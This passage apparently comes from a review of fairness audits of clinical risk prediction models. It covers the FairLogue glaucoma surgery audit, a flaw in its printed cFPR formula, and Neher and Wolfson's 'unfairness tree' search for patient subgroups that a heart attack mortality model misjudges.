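The age difference is the audit's most secure finding. Confounding could explain it only if unrecorded reasons for transfer worked very differently in younger and older patients. The finding applies only to this cutoff and this outcome, and it does not show that the score estimates risk less accurately at one age than another. The differences by race within age groups are too uncertain to act on. Neither paper establishes whether the model works better or worse for Asian, Hispanic and American Indian patients than for others.

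### Later clinical applications

Audits of this kind are still rare. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 45 prominent articles on cardiovascular and COVID-19 models and found that none evaluated any fairness metric.

Souligne and Subbian tested their FairLogue toolkit on a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will have surgery within six months, using the records of 3,880 Americans. The model correctly flagged 78% of the white women who had surgery but only 45% of the white men. The u-values were close to zero, and Souligne and Subbian take this as a sign that the gaps could be due to chance, though they warn that the method has little power when group and outcome are only weakly related. Chance is not a convincing explanation for the largest gap, between white women and white men. If about 19% of each group had surgery, as in the whole cohort,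 that 33-point gap is more than three times its standard error.

This audit used the part of the FairLogue toolkit that varies group membership and has no treatment variable, so it did not measure untreated outcomes either. The outcome was surgery, so a patient who needed an operation but never got one counts as a non-event. FairLogue also has a component for untreated outcomes, but the cFPR formula in the paper omits the weights. As printed, the formula gives the biased rate among untreated patients alone, so anyone using the toolkit should check that the code includes the weights.

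Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search for the groups in which a model performs poorly instead of naming them in advance. They applied this method to the trial of 30,510 heart attack patients described earlier, again counting those given the older drug as untreated, with death within 30 days as the outcome. Confounding is much less of a concern than in the COVID-19 audit because the trial assigned the drugs at random.

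Their "unfairness tree" works as follows:

1. Estimate Y^0 for every patient with the doubly robust method.
2. Put the patients in order of one characteristic, such as age. At each age, compare the share of all estimated deaths that occurred up to that age with the share of all predicted deaths, and record the largest gap.
3. Do the same for every other characteristic, and shuffle the data 500 times to see how large a gap chance would produce.
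4. Split the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a gap, and repeat within each part, up to five levels deep.

In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree found a group in 4.8% of runs when the model was equally accurate for everyone, and in 94% when the errors were large. Because the second step compares shares, a model that overestimates everyone's risk by the same proportion would pass.

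Neher and Wolfson fitted six models of the risk of death to a fifth of the patients, then searched another three-fifths for groups whose risk the models got wrong. The models looked similar overall, with AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.82, but one of the more detailed models underestimated the risk of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated the risk of 5,993 American patients whose heart attacks were in less dangerous parts of the heart and who had no serious heart failure. Most of the groups combined three or more characteristics, so comparing men with women, or one age group with another, would have missed them.

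The search can also use the true positive rate, which is 1 minus the cFNR. With that measure, the groups it found were defined mainly by age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. Many of the patterns reappeared in the remaining fifth of the patients. Neher and Wolfson still call the estimates exploratory, because a search that picks out the largest gaps tends to exaggerate them.
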